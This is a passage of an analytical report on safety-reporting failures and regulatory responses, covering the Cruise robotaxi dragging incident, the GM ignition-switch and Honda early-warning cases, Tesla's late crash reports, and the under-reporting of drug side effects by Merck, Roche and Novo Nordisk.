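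In November 2024 Cruise accepted a harsher account, admitting a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors agreed that technical problems had kept the dragging off the screen in the NHTSA meeting, so the charge rested on the written report. The admission settles that the report was false, but no court tested the evidence of intent, and a company may admit a charge because a trial would cost more. The messages published so far do not show whether any one person decided to leave the dragging out.

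### How the dragging came to light

NHTSA had asked for a video before its meeting with Cruise, and an official sent an upload link as the meeting ended. Cruise sent the file at 1:40 pm. According to Cruise's staff, an official told them ten days later that NHTSA had learned of the dragging only from that file. The DMV said it found out from another government agency, which it did not name. The most likely sources are NHTSA and the city departments, since they had the footage. At the 3:30 meeting, a city official had asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff confirmed that it was.

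The press also learned about the dragging from the city, when a member of San Francisco's board of supervisors told a Forbes reporter. Forbes published the story on 6 October after Cruise chose not to respond. On 10 October the DMV demanded complete footage. Three days later Cruise showed the DMV a nine-minute video from six cameras, which left out the low front views that showed the second movement most clearly. Officials insisted on the original, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

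Cruise had little chance of keeping the dragging secret. The crash happened at a downtown intersection, where onlookers looked under the car and emergency crews arrived within ten minutes. Early on 3 October an engineer warned colleagues that anyone who compared Cruise's own footage with a bystander's video on social media could work out how far the car had moved. In the break-even model, a company this likely to be found out does better to disclose at once. Cruise did have something to gain from a favourable first impression, because the DMV's director was visiting its offices that day for an already planned meeting about expanding its fleet. But if Cruise had calculated carefully, its staff would have known about the dragging before they met officials. The chief legal officer said he had gone into the DMV meeting unaware of it, and two of the four employees at the last meeting of the day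 first saw it on the video, alongside the officials they were briefing.

Luu argues that the conduct the law firm condemned is normal at technology companies and probably more open than at most of them. That is one observer's impression, but it is relevant to AI developers, who come from the same industry and mostly have less experience with safety regulators.

This was an incomplete report, one of the four kinds of silence. Cruise noticed the dragging within hours, and it reported on time a crash that was plainly above the reporting threshold because it put a pedestrian in hospital. The omission also became a delay, since the first accurate written report reached NHTSA 31 days after the false one. The public statement was worse than incomplete, because the press office repeated it after senior members of its staff knew it was untrue.

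### What the omission cost

The fines were small. Cruise offered $75,000 in January 2024 to settle with the utilities commission. It paid NHTSA $1.5 million under the consent order that September, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine two months later. Prosecutors deferred the criminal case for three years and can revive it if Cruise breaks the agreement, which requires a safety compliance programme and annual reports.

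NHTSA can fine a company for each day that it fails to file a required report properly. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the maximum at $27,874 per violation per day. By 3 November the one-day report had been deficient for 31 days and the ten-day report for 23, which at that rate comes to about $1.5 million. NHTSA did not explain in the consent order how it arrived at its figure, so the match with the fine may be a coincidence. If it is not, Cruise paid close to the maximum for two deficient reports, and that maximum was low. The order also put the company under closer supervision for two years, with regular reports on its mileage, software and traffic violations. When Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports, it added missing details to four more, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

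The business losses were much larger. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country, recalled 950 cars to change their software and paused its expansion plans. In December 2023 it announced it would cut 24% of its workforce, and eleven employees involved in the briefings left. Liedtke (2024) reported that the collision had derailed GM's ambitions for self-driving cars.

It is harder to judge how much of this Cruise lost through its silence. The DMV suspended Cruise both because the car's behaviour showed that the fleet was unsafe around pedestrians and because the omission had hindered the department's oversight. If Cruise had been candid, it would still have had a dangerous fault to repair and might have lost its permit for a time. However, the regulators were angry mostly about the omission. A highway patrol official told Cruise that his colleagues felt "punked", and Quinn Emanuel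 called the suspension a self-inflicted wound. The loss of trust probably cost Cruise far more than the fines did, because the DMV could take the cars off the road the same day.

### The reporting order since 2023

Late in 2024 Reuters reported that the Trump transition team had recommended scrapping the Standing General Order. NHTSA kept the order but amended it, effective June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. They report less serious crashes of self-driving cars monthly, and no longer have to report many of those with damage below $1,000. They also no longer have to file an update after ten days, only when they learn something materially new. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) objected that the new version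 did not meaningfully address underreporting.

A crash like Cruise's would still require a report with a full narrative. With the longer deadline, Cruise could not have claimed that it was still gathering the facts, though it already had them when it filed. Losing the ten-day update matters less than it might seem, because Cruise left the dragging out of that update too.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, proposes keeping the order in its current form for three more years and announces plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. NHTSA declined to add near misses because that would increase the order's burden on companies, which it estimates at 19,208 hours a year in total. The agency has received thousands of reports under the order since 2021, and they have informed numerous investigations.

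NHTSA has also examined Tesla's compliance with the order. In August 2025 it opened an inquiry into numerous Tesla reports about crashes that had happened several months or more earlier, according to *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems* (Shepardson, 2025). Tesla should have filed the reports within one or five days of learning of each crash. The company blamed a fault in its data collection, which it told the agency it had fixed (Claims Journal, 2025). NHTSA was still sending Tesla formal requests for information that October.

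Whether Tesla broke the order depends on when it had "notice" of each crash. NHTSA defines notice broadly, as information from any source, in any form, verified or not. If crash data reached Tesla's servers but a software fault kept it from the staff who file reports, Tesla arguably had notice from the time the data arrived. At the current maximum penalty, Tesla could be fined about $2.5 million for a single report three months overdue. If the fault stopped the data from leaving the car, Tesla may have learned of the crash only later, and its reports may have been on time.

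NHTSA could spot the delays because the reports included the crash dates. This check works only if a company eventually files a report. If Tesla's system never recorded a crash, and no driver, police officer or journalist brought it to the company's attention, NHTSA would have no report to check.

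## Why did carmakers with a duty to report defects still hide them?

Almost ten years before the Cruise crash, General Motors had a reporting scandal. For about 20 months, GM staff knew that a weak ignition switch could disable the airbags in several of its small cars, but the company did not tell NHTSA. In late 2014, Honda admitted that it had left 1,729 claims of death or injury out of its reports to the agency. Both carmakers had been legally required to report for years.

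### The two duties

A carmaker that learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that it affects safety must notify NHTSA within five working days. The five-day limit dates back to at least 1971, when Carter (1971), in *FMVSR Interpretation*, replied for NHTSA to a truck maker that wanted 15 days. In 2014 a company that broke the rule owed up to $7,000 per vehicle, but the law capped the total for a related series of violations at $35 million. A defect in 5,000 cars could reach that cap.

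Congress added a second duty in the TREAD Act of 2000, after the failures of Firestone tyres on Ford vehicles. Every quarter, carmakers must send NHTSA "early warning" data: each claim or notice of a death or injury, copies of certain technical reports from the field, and counts of complaints, warranty claims and property damage. They must send it whether or not they think anything is wrong. NHTSA can then look for patterns that the company has missed or ignored.

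### An annoyance, not a hazard

GM admitted the main facts of its case in a statement attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). GM's specification required a turning force of at least 15 newton-centimetres to move the ignition key out of the "Run" position, but the switch turned too easily in tests in 2001 and early 2002. The engineer in charge wrote to the supplier that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and approved it anyway. GM fitted it to the Saturn Ion from 2002 and the Chevrolet Cobalt from 2004, both small cars aimed at young, first-time buyers.

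In these cars, the engine could shut off on the road if the driver's knee brushed the key, and the driver would lose power steering and power brakes. The airbags also lost power, but the engineers who dealt with the complaints did not think of that.

GM knew about the stalls almost at once from its own test drivers, journalists and customers. In June 2005, two of its safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a driver's knee could switch the car off. GM treated the stalls as a "customer convenience" issue, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) explains that staff wrongly believed people could still steer a stalled car.

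GM had to recall cars with a safety defect whatever it cost, but because it had labeled this problem an inconvenience, its engineers could weigh the repair against its price. They rejected a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car, because none of the proposed fixes was "an acceptable business case". One manager argued unsuccessfully that losing power steering was a safety problem and that cost should not matter. GM instead told dealers to offer customers who complained an insert for the key, which about 430 customers received in nine years.

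The label also kept the switch problem from reaching the people who could order a recall. Only a committee of three vice presidents could declare a safety defect, and a problem had to pass through several lower meetings to reach it. The first of those meetings considered the switch in the summer of 2005, decided it was not a safety concern, and did not pass it on.

Accounts differ on whether GM made an honest mistake. GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate, and his team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. He told the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014) that the engineers had not understood that the airbags would fail. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, rejects this account in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*. It points out that stalling had been the subject of over 300 safety recalls, so GM could have recognised a defect without knowing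 anything about airbags.

The facts GM admitted give the consumer group some support. A senior manager kept the word "stall" out of the 2005 bulletin to dealers to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. He probably wouldn't have done so if he had been sure that the agency would agree with him, although NHTSA had accepted that not every stall was a safety issue. In March 2010 GM recalled Cobalts for a separate steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was a safety defect in itself. The ignition switch had the same effect, but GM did not recall cars for it then. Ignorance about the airbags may explain GM's decisions in 2005, but it can't explain why GM kept the label after the 2010 recall.

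### A new part under an old number

In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one for new cars. It had a longer plunger, the spring-loaded pin that holds the key in position. He kept the old part number, against GM's normal practice. Nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them, and the cars already on the road kept the weak one.

A 16-year-old driver died in Maryland in July 2005 and two more teenagers died in Wisconsin in October 2006, all in Cobalts whose airbags had not deployed. GM's lawyers handled the resulting claims and eventually grew worried that nobody was investigating. In July 2011 they called a meeting with the safety investigators. The investigators could see that the problem affected Cobalts only up to the 2007 model year, but GM's records showed no change to the switch. When they asked the engineer in early 2012, he denied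 any relevant change.

That spring, a GM team was looking for electrical faults at a salvage yard when one member noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned. The team measured the force with fishing scales from a bait and tackle shop. In May they repeated the test on several models with proper instruments, and most of the cars from 2003 to 2007 failed GM's own specification. GM staff now knew that the ignition switch was weak, which cars had it, and that it could disable the airbags.

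GM's investigators still did not know why later cars were better until a lawyer in Georgia found the reason. He represented the family of a 29-year-old woman who had died in a 2005 Cobalt, and his expert had compared the switch from her car with a newer one. On 29 April 2013 the lawyer questioned GM's engineer under oath and showed him X-rays of both switches. The plunger in the switch from the woman's car was much shorter. The engineer still denied knowing of any change, but the next day he took two switches apart and saw the difference. GM's investigators had been on the case for 21 months without making this comparison.

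### Twenty months "offline"

The discovery did not lead to a recall either. From the spring of 2012, managers had dealt with the switch "offline", in meetings outside the formal recall process. They wanted an affordable repair that customers would like, enough spare parts, and a complete explanation for NHTSA. In those months, what GM told the agency about its recall process bore little resemblance to how it was handling the switch.

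| Date | Inside GM | What GM told NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | Tests confirm that the switch is too weak | Nothing |
| October 2012 | The switch has not entered the recall process | GM handles safety issues methodically and efficiently |
| July 2013 | Outside lawyers warn that a jury would find the switch defective | GM answers a complaint that it is "slow to act" without mentioning the switch |
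| 7 November 2013 | The switch entered the process two days earlier, after about 804 days of formal investigation | Recall decisions take 13 days on average |
| 7 February 2014 | The vice presidents voted for a recall a week earlier | The switch is defective |

The average of 13 days may well have been accurate. GM counted from the day a problem entered the formal process, so problems that managers kept out of that process did not raise the average. The decision on the switch then took 87 days from the first formal meeting to the vote, partly because managers postponed it twice.

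In June 2013 a 23-year-old man died in Quebec in a 2007 Cobalt whose airbag did not deploy. After GM staff knew of the danger, GM dealers, who had not heard about the defect, sold about 800 used cars with the weak ignition switch. GM had certified these cars as safe, and its checklist included the ignition.

### What the delay cost GM

Death counts vary by source. GM acknowledged 15 deaths, in crashes where the switch may have kept the front airbags from deploying. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) gives 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries, while AP's *GM Reaches Deal With Feds Over Ignition Switch Issue* gives at least 169 deaths. A narrow definition of the defect lowers the count. The Center for Auto Safety objected for this reason to calling it an airbag problem, which left out people who crashed because their car had stalled.

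In 2014 GM admitted to NHTSA that it had broken the five-day rule for reporting defects, and paid the maximum fine of $35 million. The recall covered 2.19 million cars, so the fine came to about $16 a car. Without the cap, a fine of $7,000 per car could have reached $15.3 billion.

The larger penalty came in September 2015, when GM forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor in return for a three-year deferral of prosecution. Congress had set no criminal penalty for breaking the five-day rule, so prosecutors charged GM with scheming to conceal facts from a regulator and with wire fraud, which covered the misleading assurances to buyers. AP reported that GM would pay another $575 million to settle most of the civil lawsuits, and that prosecutors had charged no employees.

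Customers hardly punished GM, whose US sales rose 5.3% in 2014, the year of the scandal (Michigan Public, 2015). In the break-even model, R was small and the regulator's F was tiny for a company of GM's size. Almost all the financial punishment came from prosecutors and plaintiffs, who relied on internal documents that a manager in 2012 might not have expected outsiders to read.

### Honda's missing claims

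Honda left 1,729 claims dated from July 2003 to June 2014 out of its early-warning data (Nawaguna, 2015). It reported only 1,114 claims for the same period, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*, so NHTSA received about 39% of the claims it should have. Eight of the missing claims involved ruptured airbags made by Takata, a defect that led to very large recalls.

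Honda gave NHTSA three explanations for the claims it had not reported. Staff had failed to enter the date some claims arrived, and the software skipped claims without a date. Coding errors had excluded other claims. Honda had also read "notice" in the regulation as excluding certain third-party documents. Any company with an old database could have the first two problems, but the third was a legal interpretation that favoured Honda.

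Honda's errors all reduced the number of reports, and they lasted eleven years, though nothing in the settlement suggests that Honda set out to hide deaths. A company has little reason to look for a mistake that does it no harm and spares it awkward questions. If a software fault had instead doubled the number of deaths Honda reported, someone would probably have noticed within a quarter or two.

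Honda agreed to pay $70 million, then a record. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, this was two fines at the $35 million cap, one for failing to report deaths and injuries and one for failing to report warranty claims and other data. The first fine comes to about $20,000 for each unreported death or injury claim.

### Could NHTSA use the data it had?

The TREAD Act depends on NHTSA staff reading and understanding the data. After the GM recall, the Transportation Department's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, examined whether they did. Its report *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) describes missed signals at length.

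Between 2003 and 2013 GM sent NHTSA about 2,000 death and injury reports and 15,600 field reports on the models it later recalled. But it filed similar accounts of the ignition switch under different codes, such as "Engine and Engine Cooling" and "Electrical", and it filed its bulletin about the key under "Steering". Carmakers had to sort faults in some 15,000 components into 24 categories, and NHTSA generally let them choose the category.

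The clearest warning came from a Wisconsin state trooper who investigated the crash that killed the two teenagers. He searched NHTSA's website, found five complaints about Cobalts switching off on the road, and concluded that the key had probably moved and stopped the airbags from deploying. GM sent NHTSA his report in June 2007. Two NHTSA employees reviewed it, but neither recorded his explanation. NHTSA's crash investigators had named the same possible cause that April, but the office that decides on defect investigations never reviewed their report.

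In November 2007 a NHTSA panel rejected a proposal to investigate the Cobalt's airbags and did not record why. Staff later said the panel had believed the airbags had not deployed because the drivers weren't wearing seatbelts and the cars had left the road. A senior official had urged colleagues to "jump on" the issue. The panel asked for monitoring instead of an investigation, but the employee responsible for it left in 2008 and nobody took over.

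Some of NHTSA's failures were more mundane. One person initially screened all consumer complaints, roughly 330 a day, and set aside about nine in ten after a few seconds each. Staff who analysed airbag cases had no training in airbags. In 2012 GM began submitting most of its documents as .docx files, which NHTSA's software could not read. As a result, staff read only one of 13 relevant field reports before the recall.

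NHTSA's checks on the carmakers were no better. It had the power to inspect their records but had never used it for early-warning data, and the head of its defects office told the auditors that the agency relied on the "honor system". Some carmakers avoided the word "fire" in their reports and wrote "strange odor" instead. The auditors also reported that two NHTSA employees telephoned a carmaker in late 2011 or early 2012 because its figures looked low. The auditors did not name the company, but it was clearly Honda. The employees never received a full explanation, and the agency took no action until Honda reported itself in October 2014.

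None of this excuses GM, and the auditors did not assess whether GM had told NHTSA everything it should have. From the spring of 2012, GM had its own measurements of the switch, which NHTSA lacked. But before then, both organisations had evidence linking the switch to the airbags and failed to make the connection. NHTSA overlooked the trooper's explanation, so fuller reports from GM might have made little difference.

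### A deadline that waits for the company

The GM case shows a weakness in the five-day rule. The vice presidents voted for the recall on 31 January 2014, and GM notified NHTSA on 7 February, five working days later. GM was on time if the count starts at the vote, but about 20 months late if it starts at the salvage-yard tests.

NHTSA took the second view, and GM accepted it. But the agency learned of the earlier date only because it opened an investigation after the recall. Normally a regulator has no reason to doubt a notice with a recent decision date. Under GM's rules, no employee could notify NHTSA until the vice presidents had voted, so engineers, lawyers and a safety director could all know of a danger that the company had not yet formally "determined".

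When the duty to report begins only once a company decides that it has a defect, the company can save money by delaying that decision. In a made-up example, a recall would cost $100 million. Waiting a year might save $8 million in interest, plus $5 million in repairs if 5% of the cars are scrapped in that time. If the delay led to two more crashes, and the company settled each lawsuit for $5 million, the amount GM paid in the Georgia case, it would still come out $3 million ahead. A company that expected a criminal case would reach a different answer.

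The capped fine doesn't change this calculation. Once a company with more than 5,000 defective cars has missed the deadline, its maximum fine is the same after two weeks as after two years. The law therefore gives a late company no reason to hurry, although NHTSA can seek a smaller fine if the company reports the defect quickly.

Few of the people involved need to think in these terms. An engineer who asks for one more test is being careful, and so is a manager who wants to have spare parts ready. In December 2013 the official in charge of GM's recall process warned that "the absolute last thing we need to do" was rush a decision and then have no repair to offer. Owners do get anxious when told their car is dangerous and can't yet be fixed, but GM had already advised drivers in 2005 to take unnecessary items off their key rings. In 2012 it could have repeated that advice and explained the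 reason while it looked for a repair.

A reporting duty triggered by an event avoids most of this problem. A carmaker must report a death claim when it arrives, whatever it thinks of the cause, and the deadline under NHTSA's order on robotaxi crashes also runs from the day a company has notice. But the regulator then receives far more reports and has to work out for itself which ones matter.

### After 2014

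Under the order it signed with NHTSA, GM may no longer postpone a recall meeting on the grounds that it has not yet found the precise cause of a defect or a remedy for it. This requirement has no end date. For a year, GM also had to give NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue its investigators were considering, so the agency heard of problems at the start of an inquiry instead of the end. Separately from the order, *Barra Returns To Face Congress Post-Valukas Report* (The Truth About Cars, 2014) reports that GM's chief executive told Congress the company would now treat any unexpected shutdown as a safety concern. Honda had to write down its reporting procedures, train its staff every year and pay for two outside audits, which it agreed to publish.

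These terms applied only to the companies that signed them. In 2015, Congress raised the cap on fines to $105 million for the whole industry and created rewards for employees who report defects. The five-day reporting period still began at the same point as before.

NHTSA was slower to change. The Department of Transportation's inspector general made 17 recommendations in 2015, but found the following February that the agency had written a training plan for its defect investigators and not carried it out (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2016).

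It is hard to tell whether carmakers now report sooner. The industry set a record for recalls in 2014, and GM alone recalled more than 30 million vehicles, many of them for other faulty ignition switches. This suggests that companies could have dealt with some problems before the scandal, though nervous companies may also have recalled cars over trivial faults. Disputes continued despite the threat of fines. In 2020 NHTSA reached settlements with Hyundai and Kia over a recall of their engines. Hyundai's total penalty was $140 million, four times what GM had paid the agency, and each company had to hire an outside auditor who reports directly to NHTSA.

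## How much harm does the reporting of drug side effects miss?

General Motors delayed reporting its faulty ignition switch by putting off the decision that it was a safety defect. US drug law does not allow this kind of delay, because a company must report a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days of hearing about it, whatever it thinks the cause was. Researchers have repeatedly searched hospitals and clinics for side effects and found that most had not reached a regulator. But many of those cases went unreported because no drug company ever heard about the patient, so the figures are poor evidence of how much companies hide.

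### How a side effect becomes a report

Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects after they go on sale, exists because trials are too small to catch rare harms. If a reaction affects one user in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a one in four chance of including at least one case.

In most countries, doctors and patients can report a suspected drug reaction but are not required to. They can report it to the regulator or the manufacturer, and in the United States nearly all choose the manufacturer. Andrews (2015), in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*, quotes a researcher's estimate that only about 30,000 of 640,000 reports in 2013 went directly to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator.

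The US rule, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, requires manufacturers to report any serious and unexpected reaction to the FDA within 15 calendar days. They must report the rest in batches, quarterly for the first three years after approval and then yearly. A reaction is serious if it involves death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, and unexpected if the drug's label does not list it. Manufacturers must keep their records for ten years. They may deny that a report is an admission that their drug caused the harm.

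An event counts "whether or not considered drug related". This is sensible because even experts can rarely tell from one patient what caused a death. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide in which investigators who did not know which patients were taking the drug blamed it for five deaths. Three of those patients had been taking a placebo.

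### Nineteen reactions in twenty

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) pooled 37 studies from 12 countries. In each, researchers looked intensively for reactions among a group of patients and then counted how many had been reported to a local, regional or national system. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

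Serious reactions were somewhat more likely to be reported in general practice, but not in hospitals. In general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, where doctors see the worst cases, it was 95% for both. Nineteen studies that each followed one serious reaction to one drug had a median of 85%.

Later work confirms that the gap is large but doesn't establish its exact size. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) divided the number of reports in the FDA's database by estimates of how many people used each drug, then compared the result with the rate expected from drug labels and medical literature. For statins, the common cholesterol drugs, between 0.01% and 44% of the expected reactions had been reported, depending on the reaction. For some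 other drugs the figure exceeded 100%, so either the expected rates were too low or some of the reports were not true cases.

Reporting rates for severe skin reactions to drugs vary widely between settings. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin peels away from the body. Only 4% had been reported to the national programme. At one Australian hospital, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs.

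To report a side effect, doctors have to suspect the drug, know that a reporting system exists and find the time to use it. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) reviews attempts to increase reporting. In five studies with 21,655 participants, a training session combined with a reminder card and a report form roughly tripled the number of reports. The evidence for this is of low certainty, and the evidence on fines and payments was too weak to support any conclusion. None of the studies in the review counted false reports.

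### The part that companies control

Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events*, studied 1.6 million reports from 2004 to mid-2014 that manufacturers had to send the FDA within 15 days of receiving them. They compared the date the company received each report with the date it reached the agency, and found that companies missed the deadline for 9.94% of them. More than 40,000 of the late reports involved a death, according to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*.

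Reports of deaths were also more likely to be late. Companies sent 88% of them on time, compared with 90% of other reports, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age, sex and weight, other prescriptions and who had made the report. The difference is small, and staff may check deaths more carefully. But almost 6% of death reports took more than 90 days, compared with 4% of the others. Careful checking is a weaker explanation for delays this long, especially since the FDA wants companies to send the raw information without judging its accuracy.

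The companies' records are probably worse than these figures suggest. The researchers had to rely on receipt dates supplied by the companies, and Andrews writes that the FDA has accused manufacturers of misstating those dates and of downgrading serious events so that the deadline does not apply. The data also omit any report that a company never sent, just as NHTSA's data would omit any crash that Tesla never recorded. At the time, no company had been disciplined for missing the deadline, according to the editor of the journal that published the study, quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*.

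If 85% of serious reactions go unreported, 850 of every 1,000 are missed. If companies receive reports of the other 150 and file a tenth of them late, only 15 are late. The two percentages come from different countries and years, so this is only a rough guide, but doctors and patients who don't report reactions clearly account for far more of the missing information than companies that file late. However, a company can choose which reports to delay, and it has a motive to delay the worst ones.

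An FDA warning letter, *Novo Nordisk Inc* (2026), shows how reports can go missing without such a choice. In early 2025, inspectors at the US offices of Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes drug Ozempic, found a written procedure that let staff reject a report if the person making it thought the drug was not to blame. Staff had used it to reject the case of a user disabled by a stroke. Call-centre contractors had rejected other reports, including one of a death, for not identifying the patient, although inspectors found the identifying details in the contractors' own source documents. A report of suicidal thoughts waited seven weeks for a medical review that should have taken a day or so.

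The faulty procedure had an innocent origin, since it matched a foreign regulator's rules. But Novo Nordisk noticed the conflict with US law in April 2024 and closed its internal case that December without correcting the definition. The FDA did not say whether the company's drugs had caused any of the harms (Bloomberg Law, *Novo Warned on Lax Reporting of Ozempic Side Effects, Deaths*, 2026).

### Finding a signal when most reports are missing

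Regulators can still learn from a database that lacks most of the cases. The usual method is to compare how often a harm turns up among the reports on one drug with how often it turns up among the reports on all the others. Suppose the database holds 1,000 reports on a drug, and 30 of them name liver failure. It also holds 200,000 reports on other drugs, and 1,000 of those name liver failure. The proportional reporting ratio is

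(30 / 1,000) / (1,000 / 200,000) = 0.03 / 0.005 = 6

The share of reports that mention liver failure is six times as high for this drug as for other drugs. A common rule of thumb treats a ratio of at least 2, with at least three cases, as a signal worth investigating.

If doctors and patients report only a fraction r of all reactions, whatever the drug or harm, each of the four numbers is multiplied by r. The r cancels out, and the ratio is still 6. The ratio also stays the same if people report reactions to one drug less often than reactions to others, because both numbers for that drug shrink by the same factor. It becomes misleading when people are less likely to report a particular harm if it follows a particular drug.

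| What happens to the reports | Liver failure / all reports, this drug | Liver failure / all reports, other drugs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 200,000 | 6.0 |
| Half of all reports are never made | 15 / 500 | 500 / 100,000 | 6.0 |
| Doctors report liver failure half as often, for every drug | 15 / 985 | 500 / 199,500 | 6.1 |
| The company withholds 21 reports of liver failure | 9 / 979 | 1,000 / 200,000 | 1.8 |
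| A news story prompts 30 extra reports of liver failure | 60 / 1,030 | 1,000 / 200,000 | 11.7 |

The company in the fourth row has hidden about 2% of the reports on its drug, which is enough to remove the signal. A regulator that checked only the total number of reports would not notice. Relabelling a report hides the signal just as well as withholding it, because the report then counts towards another harm. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases in which drug companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported, just as some carmakers wrote "strange odor" to avoid the word "fire".

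Even evenly spread underreporting makes side effects harder to detect, because it leaves fewer cases. If nine in ten of the reports in the first row were missing, the database would hold 3 cases among 100 reports, compared with 100 among 20,000. The ratio would still be 6, but chance alone would produce half a case on average, and three or more cases about 1.4% of the time. A regulator monitoring 10,000 such combinations of drug and harm would see around 140 false signals.

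Reports work best for harms that are otherwise rare. The statin cerivastatin caused a severe breakdown of muscle 5 to 10 times as often as similar drugs. There were 385 known nonfatal cases among an estimated 700,000 US users. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in August 2001 because doctors were reporting fatal cases at a much higher rate than for competing drugs.

### Vioxx and the three missing heart attacks

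Merck's painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, a side effect this system is bad at catching. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who sees one has little reason to suspect a painkiller. The evidence had to come from trials, which Merck was running.

In a trial called VIGOR, about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck wanted to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach, and it was. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. The article reported heart attacks in 0.4% of patients on Vioxx (17 people) and 0.1% of those on naproxen (4 people), and suggested that naproxen might protect the heart.

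Three more patients on Vioxx had had heart attacks, bringing the total to 20. In December 2005 the journal's editors wrote in an "expression of concern" that at least two of the authors, both Merck employees, had known of the three cases more than four months before publication. The authors replied that the heart attacks had happened after the cut-off date for counting heart problems. But the trial went on counting stomach problems, where the results favoured Vioxx, for another month.

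Adding the three cases raises the ratio of heart attacks from about 4 to 5, but they mattered more because of who the patients were. According to the article, the extra heart attacks were confined to a small group who should already have been taking aspirin for their hearts. None of the three patients belonged to that group, so a doctor who relied on the article would have been wrongly reassured about most patients.

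Merck had told the FDA about the three cases in October 2000, before the article appeared, and the agency put the data on its website the following February. But few doctors read regulatory files, and those who prescribed the drug read an incomplete account in a leading journal. Merck kept selling Vioxx until September 2004, when another trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo. In 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US lawsuits.

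An assessment of six leading medical journals found that 27.1% of the articles on trials gave no information on severe adverse events, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*

### Roche and the reports nobody assessed

The failure at the Swiss company Roche was in its filing. Its US subsidiary, Genentech, ran a programme that helped patients and doctors with insurance for its drugs. The people who handled the programme's calls, some of them employed by a contractor, also heard about side effects and deaths. They recorded deaths from any cause because they needed to stop shipments and settle payments.

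During a routine inspection by the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, in early 2012, Roche identified some 80,000 reports from this programme that nobody had assessed to decide whether they should go to the EU authorities. The European Medicines Agency (2012), which coordinates the supervision of medicines in the EU, wrote that 15,161 of them were reports of deaths. The agency did not know whether the patients had died of their illnesses or of the drugs. Since many were taking cancer medicines, illness was the more likely cause in most cases.

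A Roche spokesman later said that the 80,000 had been revised down to about 23,000, according to Fox News' *European Union clears Roche drugs after probe into lax safety reports*. In 2013, however, Genentech found some 1.2 million more records from the same programme that might contain safety information. The MHRA inspected again that autumn and made two more "critical" findings, its most serious grade, according to a High Court judgment in London, *Roche v SOS for Health* (2014). The MHRA considered that Roche had cooperated fully but had not been fully diligent in making the fixes it had promised.

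Nothing in these accounts suggests that Roche was hiding a known danger. The European Medicines Agency finished reviewing the additional data in November 2013, found no important new safety concerns, and did not change its advice on any of the drugs. Roche was fortunate, because it could not have known the reports were harmless without reading them.

The EU's first case under its rules on penalties for drug companies was against Roche, which could have been fined up to 5% of its annual EU turnover. The case opened in October 2012 and closed more than five years later "without penalty", according to the European Commission's *Pharma investigations* (2017). In the meantime, Roche went to court over the second inspection. It argued that the inspectors should have told its staff they were collecting evidence for the penalty case, so that staff could have taken legal advice and relied on their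 right to silence. Wei and Heim found the same conflict between learning and accountability in other industries.

### What regulators built, and whether it helped

Drug regulators now have more than one way to check on companies. They inspect companies' reporting systems, and in the EU each company must name a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance. Regulators also search health records without waiting for anyone to report.

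Inspections clearly uncover missing reports. At Roche and Novo Nordisk, the reports were in the files of the companies or their contractors, and regulators could not have noticed that they were missing from the database. It is less clear that inspections make other companies more careful. Novo Nordisk's contractors were discarding valid reports more than a decade after Roche's problems became public, though one company is weak evidence about an industry.

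The case for the named person rests mostly on common sense. A single responsible official should make it harder for each department to assume that another has filed the report. But EU law already required Roche to have such a person in 2012, and reports still sat unread in another country with staff who worked on insurance.

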